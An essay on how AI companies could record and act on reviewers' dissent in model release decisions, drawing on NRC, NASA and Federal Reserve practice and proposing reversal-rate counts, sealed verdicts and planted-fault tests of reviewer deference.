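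People who had objected were more negative. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75% of participants in a 2013 survey said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. In 2010, the inspector general had confirmed that several employees got lower ratings right after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing caused the lower ratings.

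These surveys of objectors had very few respondents. The agency blacked out the results to protect them, but *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) includes a leaked page, which suggests that nine people who had filed differing opinions answered in 2013. In 2016 every respondent reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, concedes that "every respondent" could be one person. The larger surveys document the fear of reprisal well, but the rate of actual reprisals is not well documented.

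### Faster answers since 2026

Congress, the White House and outside groups pushed to speed up these procedures. In October 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* urged the agency to resolve differing opinions sooner, settle more of them without escalation, and match its response to each issue's safety significance.

The reform of March 2026 does much of this. Nuclear News reports that non-concurrences used to take 59 business days and that the agency now aims for 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days, which the agency did not always meet, to between 11 and 21. Staff who handle a case now work only on that case until they finish it. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

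A procedure that takes 135 business days is too slow for an AI company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 calendar days after its first public warning about the model, so an objection on the old timetable would have been answered months after the release. The new targets would just about fit within those 27 days.

Some of the time savings are riskier. A new screening tool ranks each objection by safety significance before the agency decides how much effort to spend on it, but the objector and the managers may disagree about that very significance. The agency also checks at the outset whether it has already dealt with the issue, and if so does not examine it again. This is sensible when nothing has changed, but it carries the same danger as clearing a new AI model because an old one passed.

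### NASA's formal dissent

NASA strengthened its rules on dissent after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damaged wing. NASA's rules for space flight programmes allow people to accept a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally.

In a formal dissent, the two sides write a memorandum together if time permits. It sets out the facts they agree on, along with each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The memorandum goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is informed. The manager's decision is then filed in the project's records. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal, level by level, up to the head of the agency.

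The joint memorandum is a good idea for release reviews. A director who receives a report from one side and a complaint from the other has to work out where they disagree. If both sides have signed the same list of facts, the director can go straight to the disputed point.

NASA's best-known dissent of this kind came in June 2006. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor noted their objections on the flight readiness paperwork but did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery's safe return does not prove the objection wrong, since a flight with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster would still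 return safely 49 times out of 50.

Unlike the NRC, NASA has no public tally of formal dissents, so outsiders cannot say how often they succeed. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees backed the Voyager Declaration, an open letter dissenting from budget cuts and other changes at the agency, and many withheld their names. The letter concerned policy rather than a technical judgment, but the withheld names suggest that a formal right to dissent does not by itself make people feel safe using it.

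### What publication does to a debate

A company that records dissent has to decide who will read it, and when. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Staff had long taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members did not realise that transcripts were kept. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the transcripts existed. The committee then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read it.

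In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. Votes were already public, so the change affected the discussion, where most of the disagreement was. Meade's earlier study of the transcripts found that members disagreed with the proposed interest rate about 30% of the time in discussion but cast dissenting votes only about 7.5% of the time.

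In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat looked for both a benefit and a cost of transparency. People who expect an audience may prepare more thoroughly, which the paper calls discipline, or avoid taking risks in what they say, which it calls conformity. Both effects should be stronger in newer members, who have more of their reputation still to build. The economists used software that sorts speech by topic to compare newer members with veterans before and after 1993.

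Hansen and colleagues found both effects. After 1993, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they joined in less and stayed closer to the topics Greenspan raised. Other members also took up the newer members' topics more often, so the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity.

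This is one committee under one chairman, and influencing a discussion doesn't necessarily improve the decision. The pattern is still worrying for a release review, because the preparation appeared in the account of the evidence, while the conformity appeared in the debate over what to do, where a company most needs people to object.

### Named, anonymous or delayed

Recording an objection under its author's name gives the author a reason to prepare it well, and lets later reviewers ask questions and judge how much the author knows about the subject. But the author may suffer for objecting. Anonymity removes some of that fear but makes a vague objection hard to follow up.

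The NRC directive did not allow anonymous differing professional opinions, but an employee could give an unsigned one to a manager who agreed to act as a go-between for questions and answers. An AI company could do the same, with a board member or an outsider as the go-between. This would give little protection in a small group. If an advisory group has six members and only one works on biology, everyone will know who wrote the objection about biology.

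Delaying publication gives people only limited protection, since members of the interest-rate committee became more cautious even though their transcripts were published five years later. The effect may be weaker for a company's internal record because it has fewer readers than a published transcript, although the author's boss is one of them.

A company could ask reviewers for a signed, carefully prepared account of the evidence, since publicity seems to improve that part, and collect their probabilities and verdicts through the go-between. It could also publish yearly totals of how many reviews drew a written objection and how many of those objections changed the decision. The totals would expose nobody if there were enough cases, but two or three objections a year may be few enough to identify someone.

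### What AI companies promise

OpenAI has committed to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and the reports the group receives. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive material. OpenAI's framework does not require the record to show who in the group disagreed, or why. Since the chair can make the final decision when the group needs one, a recommendation backed by a narrow majority could reach the chief executive in the same words as a unanimous one.

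The internal feedback that Anthropic sends its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is closer to a dissent record. But the policy does not require the officers to answer each objection, and the directors normally receive the feedback after the decision. In nearly every case, the NRC must answer an objection before it makes the decision.

Both companies also have channels for reporting breaches of their rules. At Anthropic, staff can report possible noncompliance with the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company promises to investigate, protect the reporter from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revision of these rules that added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about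 violations of its framework or how the company carries it out.

These channels are for whistleblowing and would not help Carla much. If everyone followed the procedure and she only thinks the evidence is too weak, she has no violation to report. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were right.

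Neither company publishes its reviewers' objections, how many reviewers objected to a given model, or how often an objection changed a decision. According to reports in late 2026, many employees doubted whether their employers' strongest models were safe to release. Figures on objections would help outsiders judge whether such doubts reach the review. Companies could publish these figures without waiting for an outsider's report, which they may be able to veto.

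### Why few reversals prove nothing

Dissent records help only if later reviewers act on them, so a company also needs to check whether its review stages still add information. The obvious measure is the reversal rate, the share of files on which a stage reaches a different verdict from the previous stage. A board that has approved 20 models in a row appears to be deferring to earlier approvals.

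A record with no reversals may not be a sign of deference. In the review of Larch, 64 of every 65 models that reach the third stage are safe, so a perfect reviewer at that stage would reverse one verdict in 65 and would have a 73% chance of reversing none in 20 files. A reviewer who never opened a file would also reverse none. Even a perfect reviewer would need nearly 200 files to have a 95% chance of at least one reversal, and no AI company releases that many frontier models in a decade.

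A high reversal rate would not settle the matter either, since a stage that objected at random would also have one. Each stage's rate is still worth recording, because a sudden drop after a change in the procedure would be a warning. The count should include delays, added conditions and requests for more tests. According to its chair, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has caused delays by requesting more data, and a count of formal reversals alone would miss most of them.

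### Verdicts before and after disclosure

If a company collects sealed verdicts, it can see who changes their mind after learning what others concluded. A change could reflect deference or learning, so the company should disclose the earlier stage's decision and reasons in two steps. Reviewers first learn only that the earlier stage approved the model, and give a second verdict. They then read that stage's reasons and give a third.

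Suppose that over several years reviewers seal 12 verdicts of "hold". If nine become approvals at the first step, when reviewers see only the earlier verdict, those nine reviewers deferred to it without knowing the reasons. If the nine change only at the second step, when reviewers see the reasons, the reasons probably persuaded them. Some people change their minds because someone asks them twice, so a comparison group should give a second verdict without learning anything new. In the Harvard grant competition, nobody in such a group changed a score.

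This test probably understates deference in an ordinary review, where reviewers hear of the earlier approval before they have committed to a written verdict. It also cannot detect reviewers who have stopped looking for problems, because reviewers who miss a problem will approve at every step.

### Planting faults in the file

To test directly whether reviewers are deferring to earlier approvals, a company has to plant problems in the material they review. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them.

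An AI company could copy old review files and plant one serious fault in each copy, such as a table that leaves out failed runs, or results from an earlier version of the model. Second reviewers would then examine the copies. Half of the copies, chosen at random, would include a note that the first reviewer had approved, and the rest would include no earlier verdict. Someone outside the review would keep the list of faults and make sure that no altered file could influence a real decision.

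Suppose the company does this with 40 files and gets these results:

| First verdict | Faults caught | Rate | Plausible range (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Shown as an approval | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

At face value, the visible approval doubles the share of faults that second reviewers miss, from 30% to 60%. If first reviewers also miss 30% and the two stages' errors are otherwise independent, the share that gets past both rises from 9% to 18%. That is a serious loss, but the second stage still helps, because 30% would get through without it.

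With so few files, the company can't be sure that the approval made any difference. If it made none, chance would still produce a gap of at least six faults, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The plausible range for the true gap is about zero to 54 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 70% to 40%, the company would need about 42 files in each group. It would need more if the same few reviewers examined all of them, because one careless reviewer could account for many of the misses.

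The same small test is much better at ruling out complete collapse. Reviewers who approved every file unread would catch nothing, and these caught eight. But the company must also include files with no planted fault, because if reviewers flagged 40% of those too, their eight catches would be no better than guessing.

If reviewers miss a fault when they can see an earlier approval, the approval has probably made them look less carefully, and hiding it from them should help. Reviewers who describe the fault in their notes but still approve either trusted the first reviewer's judgement or did not want to contradict it. In that case, a dissent record would at least pass their findings to the next stage.

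Reviewers who know that faults may have been planted will read more closely, which makes the results look better than everyday practice. A company that plants faults regularly might accept that distortion, since it wants closer reading. A single company would find the shortage of cases harder to overcome, but several companies could run the same test on their own files and pool the counts without sharing confidential information about their models.
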